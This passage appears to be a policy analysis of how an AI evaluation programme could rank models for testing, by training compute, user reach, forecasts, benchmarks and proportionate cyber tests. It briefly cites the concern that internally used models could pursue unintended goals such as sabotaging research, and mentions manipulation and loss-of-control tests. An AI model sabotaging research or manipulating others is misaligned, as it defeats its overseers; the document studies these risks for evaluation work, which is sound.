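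EU law helps identify the largest models, since the duty to notify covers open-source models too, as the European Commission confirms. The current text of the AI Act, on the Commission's *Article 52* page, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Act doesn't require the Commission to list a model before its release, so other programmes can't rely on the list for early warning.

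Public signals can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI finds large models by checking recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of benchmark leaderboards (including Chinese ones) and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. When a developer discloses too little about training, Epoch estimates the compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure 7.9 × 10^24, so the method wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. A programme that relies on such estimates should also list models whose estimates fall somewhat below its threshold.

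These methods find only models that already exist. As soon as a developer publishes a strong open model, a programme could add an entry for its expected successor. The entry would be mostly guesswork, but it would prompt someone to contact the developer while there was still time to arrange access.

### Narrow tools

The EU's guidelines exclude specialised models, such as those for transcription or weather forecasting, if they lack general abilities. This applies even to a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission normally begins to treat a model as general-purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025).

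A specialised model can be dangerous in its own field even if it was trained with little compute, although leaving out weather models seems harmless. Epoch AI searched audio, biology and game-playing for publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so a list with that threshold would have contained no biological design tools. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate ESM3, a protein model trained with only 10^24 FLOP, as a systemic risk.

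Narrow tools are expensive to assess because each field needs its own specialists and tests. A team that evaluates chatbots can't easily switch to protein models for two weeks. It would make sense to list only the fields in which a tool could contribute to a severe event. University groups build some of these tools and may never have dealt with a testing institute, so programmes would have to look for early signs of new tools in preprints, conference talks and grant announcements.

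### Models used only inside the developer

A developer may use a model internally for months before release, or never release it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that such models already put the public at risk. Thieves could steal a model's parameters, employees could misuse it, and it could pursue goals its developer didn't intend, for instance by sabotaging research. The risk of theft begins once the model is trained, even if nobody uses it.

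METR accepts that testing before public release prevents many harms, but considers it insufficient. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asks them to forecast what their next models will be able to do, secure the parameters and be more open about unreleased models. An outside evaluator can do only some of this work, and only if it knows the model exists.

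Unreleased models that only a company's own staff use are the hardest for an outside programme to list. A company's most advanced unreleased model is a commercial secret, and evaluators might have to work on the company's premises. The model may also still be changing, so some results would soon be out of date. A ranking by number of users would put it last, so listing it would be worth the effort only if the ranking also considered risk.

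The law gives little help in finding out about models that developers use only internally. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps staff to design the next model seems to fall outside this description. Outsiders might notice a new data centre or a remark by an employee, but they would learn little about the model from either. A programme therefore needs an agreement that obliges the developer to report large training runs and internal use. The existing agreements are voluntary, so a developer could refuse such a clause.

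### How many models to expect

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divided this amount among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The middle columns are running totals, and the last column counts only that year's new models with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far.

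| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the 90% intervals contained every actual count. They had used data from those same years to build the forecast, so this result supports the method less than a test on other years would.

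A later count by Epoch AI is a slightly better check on the forecast. Epoch lists 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it can't rule out. The newest models on the list date from spring 2025. The forecast's medians were 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and a straight line between them gives a total in the low thirties for that spring, so the forecast was about right for those few months. The count doesn't extend into 2026, so it can't show whether growth then sped up as predicted.

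Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. This is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models, so any bias in the database affects both.

The figures also depend on what counts as one model. Neither forecast counts modified versions separately. For example, V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, count as one model because R1 is V3 with further training. A list that included every version would be much longer.

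The ten-person team described earlier has 220 person-weeks a year for evaluations. The medians of these forecasts imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Light tests of all of them would take 96 person-weeks, leaving time for 12 standard evaluations. In 2028 there would be about 48 new models, and light tests of them would take 144 person-weeks, leaving time for seven standard evaluations. If each of those 48 models came in three versions that needed separate light tests, the tests would take 432 person-weeks, almost twice what the team has.

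A much lower threshold would be unworkable without more staff or quicker tests. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that at least 324 models probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP. Light tests of all of them would take the team more than four years.

The number of new models near the frontier stays at around 15 a year, roughly AISI's recent rate of testing. The ten-person team could give each of them a standard evaluation and still have time for one elevated evaluation and 11 light ones. A threshold that rises with the largest model therefore suits a programme of fixed size. Kumar and Manning point out that the threshold's merit depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or its position relative to the frontier. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone build a weapon, the twentieth model to reach that level is still dangerous, even if the frontier has moved far beyond it. A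 programme could therefore use the moving threshold to plan its deeper evaluations but keep older and smaller models on the list.

### When to rank again

Outside evaluators get so little notice that a programme needs a provisional ranking well before a developer offers access. The programme could first rank a system when a large training run begins, since the developer already knows roughly how much compute the run will use. It should then move the system up or down the ranking as it learns more.

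A jump in capability during training is the earliest reason to rank the candidates again. The AI Security Institute has suggested testing when a model passes the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, even if training is still under way. Only the developer can see those results, so the agreement would have to require the developer to share them. Evaluators might then have weeks to prepare instead of days.

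Features added after a model's release can change what it can do. The AI Security Institute's examples are web search, links to other software, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once) and a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Longer autonomy can also change what a model can do, because an agent that can work for hours without supervision can attempt a break-in with many more steps. Developers usually announce such features in release notes, but often too late for anyone to test them beforehand.

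Some changes come from outside the developer. A new agent framework or a new way around safeguards can make dozens of models more dangerous on the same day. When that happens, the programme should review the whole list.

If a developer plans to release a model's weights, the programme should rank the model again when it learns of the plan, while the developer can still delay or cancel the release.

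A model's use can grow without any change to the model. Suppose a chatbot becomes the default assistant in a messaging app and goes from two million users to 60 million. At one injury per 100,000 users, the expected number of injuries rises from 20 to 600. The kind of use can change too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into a higher legal risk tier when someone adapts it for a high-risk field. A hospital might start using a general writing assistant to decide which emergency patients to see first.

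These triggers will miss gradual changes, such as a steady rise in users, so a programme also needs a regular review, perhaps monthly. New rankings should normally affect only evaluations that haven't started. Otherwise a month with many announcements could leave the team with several half-finished evaluations and no results.

DeepSeek shows how quickly a system's place in the ranking can change. The company released V3 in late December 2024 and R1, which had the same base but much stronger reasoning, on 20 January 2025. It also published the weights of R1 and of six smaller models distilled from it. Within a week, the DeepSeek app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. A programme that had ranked V3 in December and treated R1 as the same model would have misjudged both capability and reach by the end of January. Neither model is among the 33 on Epoch AI's list, so a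 threshold of 10^25 FLOP might have left both out. The testing institutes don't publish their rankings, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them moved DeepSeek up that month. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models later in 2025, after millions of people had already used them.

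## Ranking systems by expected use

The case for a usage rule is that even a low rate of harm affects many people when a system has very many users. If a system has N users and harms a share p of them, the expected number of people harmed is N × p. The usage rule ranks systems by N alone, which is reasonable when N differs between systems far more than p does. AI products range from a few thousand users to more than a billion, so a fault in the smallest would have to be several hundred thousand times as common to harm as many people as the same fault in the largest.

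Ranking by number of users is less reliable for systems of similar size. If a companion app with two million users harms one in 1,000 of them, it harms 2,000 people. A general chatbot with 20 million users would rank higher, but if it harms one in 100,000, it harms only 200 people.

### A small share of ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains some of the best figures on how small shares add up. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million that month:

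800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The Decoder did the same calculation for possible signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI found in 0.07% of weekly users, and got about 560,000 people. OpenAI also found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users. These groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

The figures count people in distress, not people whom the model harmed. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, and some may have got useful help from it. Estimating harm also requires knowing what share of these people got a bad answer and what share of bad answers made things worse. OpenAI published only a relative change for bad answers, a fall of about 65% in replies that didn't fully meet its standards, and nothing on how often they made things worse. If, to use an invented figure, one in 100 of the 1.2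 million had received a bad answer before the improvement, that would have been 12,000 people a week, and a 65% fall would have left 4,200.

Even the count of people in distress is uncertain. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. Among a million people, it correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also 9,999 who are healthy. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases, and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

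The same publication gives a stronger reason to test widely used models first. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model, on more than 1,000 mental health conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. The earlier version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the October version in 92%. The failure rate in ordinary use was much lower, but hundreds of millions of people had access to the earlier version, and a test before its release might have found the weakness. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. A correction to the default model also reaches 400 times as many people as the same correction to an app with two million users would.

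### How to count a model's users

A usage rule needs a definition of a user. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study of the reach criterion in Annex XIII of the AI Act. They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but its conclusions are not the Commission's.

The definition of reach covers only direct interaction, in which a person gives the model an input and it responds. It includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article a chatbot wrote or whose email goes through an AI spam filter. If it included such people, nearly every internet user would be within reach of the major models and the measure would be useless.

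That exclusion is practical, but it can miss models that have few users and affect many people. If three recruiters use a model to sort 50,000 job applications, a ranking by number of users would put it near the bottom, although a bias in the model could deny thousands of people an interview. Röttger and colleagues also leave aside models in critical settings such as hospitals and power grids, where the place of use matters more than the number of users.

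For a chatbot or other interface, the company would count the registered users who send a model more than N requests in a period T. If people can use the interface without registering, the company would instead count unique IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). This is less exact, since one person may connect from home, work and a phone. The proposal leaves N open, except that it should be above one so that people who try a model once don't count. The suggested period is one month.

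Counting is harder when people reach the model through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to it. The company running the API can count the accounts that make more than N requests, but one account may belong to an app with three million users. Röttger and colleagues therefore want the app's maker to report how many users the app has, too. If a model has 40 million users in its developer's chatbot, 20,000 API accounts and three million users in an outside app, the total is 43.02 million. The app is counted twice, as an API account and through its users, but this hardly changes the total. People who use both the chatbot and the app are also counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect of double counting to be negligible.

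Outsiders could collect measures such as downloads from Hugging Face, Google search volume, news coverage and mentions on social media. These show that a model is popular in some sense, but not how many people used it last month or how many of them were in the EU. Closed models can't be downloaded, and a developer could easily inflate its mentions on social media. Surveys also fail, because people may know that they use ChatGPT, but few know which version of which model answered them, and the authority would have to question a large sample every month or so.

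A testing programme can be less strict about public data than a regulator can, because it only needs a rough ranking, while a regulator has to know when a model crosses a legal threshold. If one open-weight model has a hundred times as many downloads as another, it probably has more users too. If two models have similar numbers of downloads, those numbers are little evidence of which has more users.

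Röttger and colleagues propose that companies that make models available report monthly user counts for each model to the authority, which would add up the counts from all the companies that offer the same model. They would exempt companies with few users, and they expect a plausible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. A second, much higher threshold, perhaps in the millions, would determine when a model's number of users affects its legal status. Because nobody has the data to set either threshold well, Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies start reporting several months before any duties depend on the numbers.

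They also expect use to follow a power law, with a few models serving most users and a long tail serving few each. Suppose a programme can test only 20 of 200 systems. If the second-largest system has half as many users as the largest, the third has a third as many, and so on, the 20 largest account for 61% of all use. If the numbers fall with the square of the rank, so that the second has a quarter as many users as the first, the 20 largest account for 97%. Testing 20 systems at random would cover 10% of use on average. Nobody knows how steep the real pattern is, but if harm is roughly proportional to use, any pattern of this kind favours testing the largest systems.

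### Less severe harm that is already happening

Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. They suggest, for example, that a chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation might slightly shift the opinion of each person who asks about the subject. The effect on one person is trivial, but across millions of users it could influence public debate. A slight political slant matters to society only when many people use the same model, whereas bad medical advice can injure a model's only user.

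They conclude that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, so its risks are probably less severe than those from dangerous capabilities. But they write that risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now", because so many people already use these models in ordinary ways. Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are.

The claim that the harm has begun is plausible, but it is inferred from widespread use and the tendency of models to have biases, not from measurements of how far any model has moved its users' opinions. There may therefore be good evidence that some harm is occurring but poor evidence of how large it is.

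Their argument also affects what a programme should test once it has chosen a system. A team that specialises in cyber attacks and pathogens would learn little about a popular chatbot's political slant or its answers to people in distress. Röttger and colleagues warn that a regulator covering both kinds of risk would need both kinds of expertise, which could strain its resources. The same is true of a testing institute. If it adopted a usage rule without hiring anyone new, it might not run the tests that widely used systems need.

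### Forecasting reach before release

Monthly reports from companies only help after a release. Before a release, a programme can roughly forecast the number of users by multiplying the number of people who will have access to the model by the share likely to use it, then adding the people who will reach it through other companies.

Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, of whom more than 100 million paid. The table uses these round numbers for three hypothetical releases. The shares in the third column and the figure of five million people on the most expensive plan are guesses.

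| Planned release | People with access | Share who use it | Forecast weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New default model for everyone | 1.2 billion | 95% | 1.14 billion |
| Optional model for paying users | 100 million | 30% | 30 million |
| Agent on the most expensive plan | 5 million | 40% | 2 million |

The default setting affects expected use most, because most people probably never change it. Price comes second, since only about one in 12 of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. Anthropic's free plan includes neither Fable nor Opus models, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), so their reach through Anthropic's own app depends on how many people subscribe.

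Distribution deals can matter as much as price. If a phone maker with 500 million active devices installed the optional model as its assistant, and one owner in five used it, the forecast would rise from 30 million to 130 million. Developers negotiate such deals long before announcing them, so a programme with a testing agreement could ask about them. It could also ask for the developer's own demand forecast, which the developer needs anyway to plan its computing capacity. A developer that wanted to avoid a test would have a reason to give a low figure, so the forecast would be worth comparing with the actual number of users a month after release.

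Extrapolating from past growth is unreliable. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the weekly user numbers that OpenAI has disclosed since 2023. ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users in December 2024 to 500 million at the end of March 2025, a gain of at least 50 million a month. At that rate it would have had about 1.35 billion by the end of August 2026, but it had only just passed a billion.

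Correcting the forecast then would have led to the opposite mistake, a forecast that was too low. ChatGPT had added about 200 million weekly users between October 2025 and August 2026, or roughly 20 million a month. At that rate it would have had 1.02 billion by late September, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that it had 1.2 billion.

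Comparisons with other products have similar problems. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares several chatbots and social networks by time since launch, and finds that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion. A forecaster who had used Facebook as a guide to ChatGPT would have expected it to grow less than half as fast as it did. A new company's first product is even harder to forecast, because the company has no existing users.

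Companies also change who gets access. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", AI agents that are always on and act without a prompt. At first only the Pro plan and some business plans included them, and people in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland couldn't use them. Mediasat reports that by early December they were available worldwide on the $20-a-month Plus plan and on by default for large corporate customers. If a September usage forecast had assumed that the original limits would last, it would have been far too low by Christmas.

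Finally, the model a person chooses isn't always the one that answers. OpenAI has redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Anthropic's Fable passes some requests about cybersecurity and biology to an Opus model, according to Quick Online Tips. A model that relatively few people choose could therefore answer many of the most sensitive questions. Evaluators would need to ask the developer how it routes requests, because product-level user counts don't show this.

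These errors matter more near the cut-off, where testing capacity runs out, than at the top of the ranking. In the simple pattern of 200 systems, forecasting half the true number of users for the largest system leaves it tied for first place, so the programme still tests it. The same error moves the 15th system to about 30th, so a programme that can test only 20 misses it. It would be sensible to forecast a range for each system near the cut-off and spend any extra research time there.

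### People, requests and agents

Reach is the number of people who use a system, so someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as someone who runs it all day. In OpenAI's 2025 figures, possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages. The share of users is more useful for estimating how many people might need help, and the share of messages for estimating how often a model has to respond well.

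Use can also grow much faster than the number of users. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, Sam Altman said that weekly ChatGPT users had risen from 100 million to 800 million since 2023. According to a transcript on Coconote, API traffic had grown 20-fold, from about 300 million tokens a minute to six billion, while the number of developers had only doubled. Willison (2025) recorded the 2023 figure as 200 million in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, which would make the increase 30-fold. The two developer counts aren't quite comparable, since the first was weekly and the second covered everyone who had built something with OpenAI's tools. Even so, a count of API accounts would have missed most of the growth in API use.

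OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that individuals use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. If each question carries a small chance of harm, the harm per user rises with the number of questions, so a forecast based on last year's rate per user will be too low.

Differences in revenue per customer suggest that some companies' models are used more heavily than others. According to Mediasat, Anthropic has about 40 million customers and had $17 billion in revenue last quarter, or $425 per customer. OpenAI brings in $10 billion a quarter, which is at most $100 per paying user. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its customers are businesses, and one business account could cover thousands of employees. The comparison therefore can't measure how heavily each person uses the models, but it suggests that ranking the two companies by customers is a poor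 guide to how much work their models do.

Autonomous agents further weaken the link between the number of users and the amount of activity. Each dot has its own cloud computer for browsing the web. It can sign in to accounts and make purchases with the user's permission, though the user must confirm each payment. It may work through the night after a single instruction, yet its owner counts as one user, just like someone who asks a chatbot for recipes.

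If 5,000 companies each run 200 agents around the clock, the agents work 24 million hours a day. A chatbot with 50 million daily users who each spend ten minutes on it is active for about 8.3 million hours a day. The chatbot has 10,000 times as many accounts, but the agents are active for almost three times as many hours. Röttger and colleagues reject the number of API calls as a measure of reach because one user can make many calls. That is right for counting the people whom a biased chatbot might influence. For an agent that might delete files or attack another company's network, the number of actions it takes seems more relevant.

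A programme could record both figures for each system, but it would need the developer's help to get the second. Hours of use are also hard to compare, since an hour of sorting invoices is hardly equivalent to an hour of changing a bank's software. The programme would also need a fixed definition of a request. When OpenAI compared ChatGPT's searches with Google's, it reportedly counted every question that triggered a web search, so one conversation could count several times.

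### Specialised biological tools

Better counts of users and activity would still leave out systems that few people use but that could contribute to a severe event. Examples include AI-enabled biological tools, which researchers use to design proteins, predict how a virus might mutate or plan experiments. In 2025 the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a risk index of such tools.

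For *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools from 76 countries: 890 in the scientific literature, 196 through experts and 45 through a targeted search. They judged that 367 of these might have capabilities at the frontier of their field, and chose 57 for detailed assessment. They then scored each tool on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was.

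RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they need a closer look case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. It cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

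A usage rule would almost certainly leave these tools untested. Even if each of the 1,131 had 10,000 users, which seems generous for specialised research software, they would have 11.3 million users in total, less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

The index is a limited guide to what a programme should test. The team picked the 57 tools partly to cover different tasks and designs, so the 23% rated Red cannot be assumed to apply to all biological tools. The total also varies slightly between accounts, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives it as 1,107. A bigger problem for evaluators is that the index does not disclose which tools made the final 57, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Withholding the list makes sense if it would help someone looking for a weapon, but a testing programme would have to ask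 for it or repeat the work.

The index is also a snapshot of a fast-changing field. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building an observatory that would track new tools continuously, and only trusted government users would have access to the more detailed assessments.

A high rating doesn't mean that a tool is enough to make a weapon. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a later RAND report that calls AI-enabled bioweapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk. The expertise needed to run the tools has probably kept many people from misusing them, but less expertise may soon be needed. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects people to send biological questions to general AI agents, which will run the specialised tools for them. In July 2026 the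 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote that agents can already do the first steps of choosing and operating several such tools. Through agents, a tool with 500 human users could do work for thousands of people who don't know it exists.

### Powerful models with few users

Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that Anthropic withheld from the public, shows the same gap. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access in April 2026 to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) counts roughly 50 initial partners and announces about 150 more in June.

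If 100 people at each of those 200 organisations used the model, it had 20,000 users, or one for every 60,000 people who use ChatGPT. Its effects were large for so few users. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the data came from only 33 organisations, an average of about 3,900 each. By October, Anthropic's own scans had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious, and software makers had released about 9,300 patches.

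These are Anthropic's figures, and the company has an interest in showing that its model is powerful. The work was also defensive, but someone who stole the model, or an employee who misused it, could look for the same kinds of flaws in order to attack. Anthropic warned that if such capabilities spread to people who don't use them safely, the consequences for economies and national security could be severe.

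Restricting access lowers the risk considerably, as a defender of the usage rule could point out, because 200 vetted organisations are less likely to misuse a model than a billion strangers. But the risk doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users, because a single theft could be enough to cause harm. The restriction also protects the public only while it lasts. In October Anthropic reorganised the scheme into three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and opened the lowest to security teams, maintainers of open-source software and researchers who have reported flaws before.

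A system's rank also depends on whether the programme counts users by product or by model. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos to ordinary subscribers as Fable, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Quick Online Tips. Mythos has very few users as a product, but it would rank far higher if the programme also counted everyone who uses the same model through Fable.

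## Ranking systems by risk

Ranking by risk would put Mythos near the top of the list and a popular chatbot based on old technology well below it. But a programme has to rank systems before evaluating them. Ideally it would estimate the probability and size of the harm directly, as nuclear regulators do, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls such estimates for AI highly unreliable. Programmes therefore use proxies. The easiest to apply needs only the developer's training records, while the hardest require detailed knowledge of the finished product.

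### Training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the standard case for using training compute to rank systems by risk. A model trained with more compute tends to make smaller errors in predicting text, smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to go with greater risk. Each of these links is loose, and larger models have even done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

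Training compute is attractive for ranking systems by risk mainly because a developer can calculate it early and cheaply. One Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks. The developer must reserve the chips well in advance, and the company renting them out can confirm the total without seeing the model. A developer can't easily cheat, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares small developers, since Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26.

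In the best-known case against compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called them shortsighted and pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Small models were also overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because a small model trained on a great deal of text can use more compute than its size suggests. But Hooker also found that toxic output and leaks of training data occur in models far below either threshold. She proposed a threshold adjusted to each year's models and an index that combines several measures.

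Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. In their view, the thresholds are a first filter, and evaluations should then be used to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well, and that registering a large model places very little burden on its developer.

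That is a good argument for using compute to draw up a list of candidates. It is less convincing as an argument for using compute to allocate a programme's 20 evaluations, because a dangerous model with a low compute figure goes untested. The EU and California still use compute thresholds in law, and AISI relied on compute in its first year.

### What has weakened the compute proxy

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Later in 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Developers could now get better answers by using more compute each time the model ran, and the legal thresholds don't count that compute. *Beyond Training* compares the EU's threshold with a since-revoked American one and Britain's voluntary code, and finds that none of them mentions compute at run time.

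Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how much this matters. Each tenfold increase in run-time compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal compute on a task, the exponent becomes:

24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, although its training compute is only a tenth of the EU's threshold. Even a hundredfold increase would bring it to the equivalent of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

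This is an upper estimate for most purposes. Ord notes that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of extra compute, and that the gains are largest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking seems to be one of these tasks, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but growing a pathogen in a laboratory probably isn't. Ord suggests that regulators could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, but he concedes that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

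Distillation is another way below the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The EU Act's preamble counts the compute that goes into making such examples, but it is tiny. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters writes 1,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token:

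2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP

This is less than a millionth of the EU's threshold. Distillation can't advance the frontier, because it requires a teacher model that is already good, but it can quickly spread frontier skills to small models.

Ordinary training also needs less compute over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If a model needs 10^25 FLOP today, an equally capable one would need 1.1 × 10^24 in two years at the slow rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the fast one. Even at the slow rate, a developer could train a model a year from now that stays below the threshold and matches one just above it today.

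Developers' growing budgets also push more models over any fixed threshold, and Kumar and Manning expect the number added each year to grow. The threshold therefore covers dozens of models that resemble ones already tested and misses small models that can do what only much larger ones could do before. Heim and Koessler recognised pressures in both directions and thought it unclear whether thresholds should move up or down. High training compute is still a reason to expect something new from a model, but low compute is no longer good evidence that a model is weak.

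### General capability scores

A programme can also compare how well models do on general benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to assess than the risk itself. AISI uses this proxy to look for models that match the state of the art, and the EU Act uses it to define high-impact capabilities. Benchmark scores reflect the effects of distillation and more efficient training, which compute figures miss. They also reflect reasoning at run time if the testers allow enough of it.

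Benchmark scores come from running the model, so before release the programme needs either access to the model or the developer's own results. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, but if high scores bring closer scrutiny, it has a reason to make the model do badly instead. Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum.

An average score can hide a dangerous skill. Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 in nine fields and 95 in virology. Its average is 45.5, so it ranks below a model that scores 60 in everything. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) similarly argues that a model below the frontier may still be able to help with a cyber or nuclear attack, and that general scores often don't measure this.

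### Screening tests and proportionate evaluation

Screening tests look for dangerous skills directly. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity tests as quite mature but those for manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage. In one manipulation test, for example, an AI tries to persuade another AI to transfer money to it. Evaluators may learn little from the result about how the model would treat a lonely teenager.

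*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest, shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger because real attackers don't get such hints. BountyBench sets more realistic tasks from several stages of an attack, but evaluators have to set up and coordinate several computer systems. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the most reliable statistics, but appears to be the most expensive.

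The article was published in *Science* in February 2026 and grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. Several of its authors work there but wrote in a personal capacity. The article is about how much testing a regulator may demand from a developer. EU law requires such demands to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced.

A test is suitable if it reveals enough about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest judging this by how realistic and rigorous the test is, whether it can detect differences in performance, and how closely it relates to a specific harm. A test is necessary if every less burdensome test works less well. It is balanced if the burden doesn't clearly outweigh what the regulator learns. Requiring CyberGym would probably be out of balance for a model that had plainly failed HonestCyberEval, but much easier to justify for one that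 had exploited every planted flaw.

This leads to a sequence like AISI's three depths of testing, in which evaluators move to a more expensive test only if a cheaper one gives an unclear or worrying result. If no risk estimate exists, they can choose where to start based on early signs such as the training data, the developer's methods or a plan to release the weights. Precaution, which is also a principle of EU law, favours continuing to test until the evaluators are reasonably confident.

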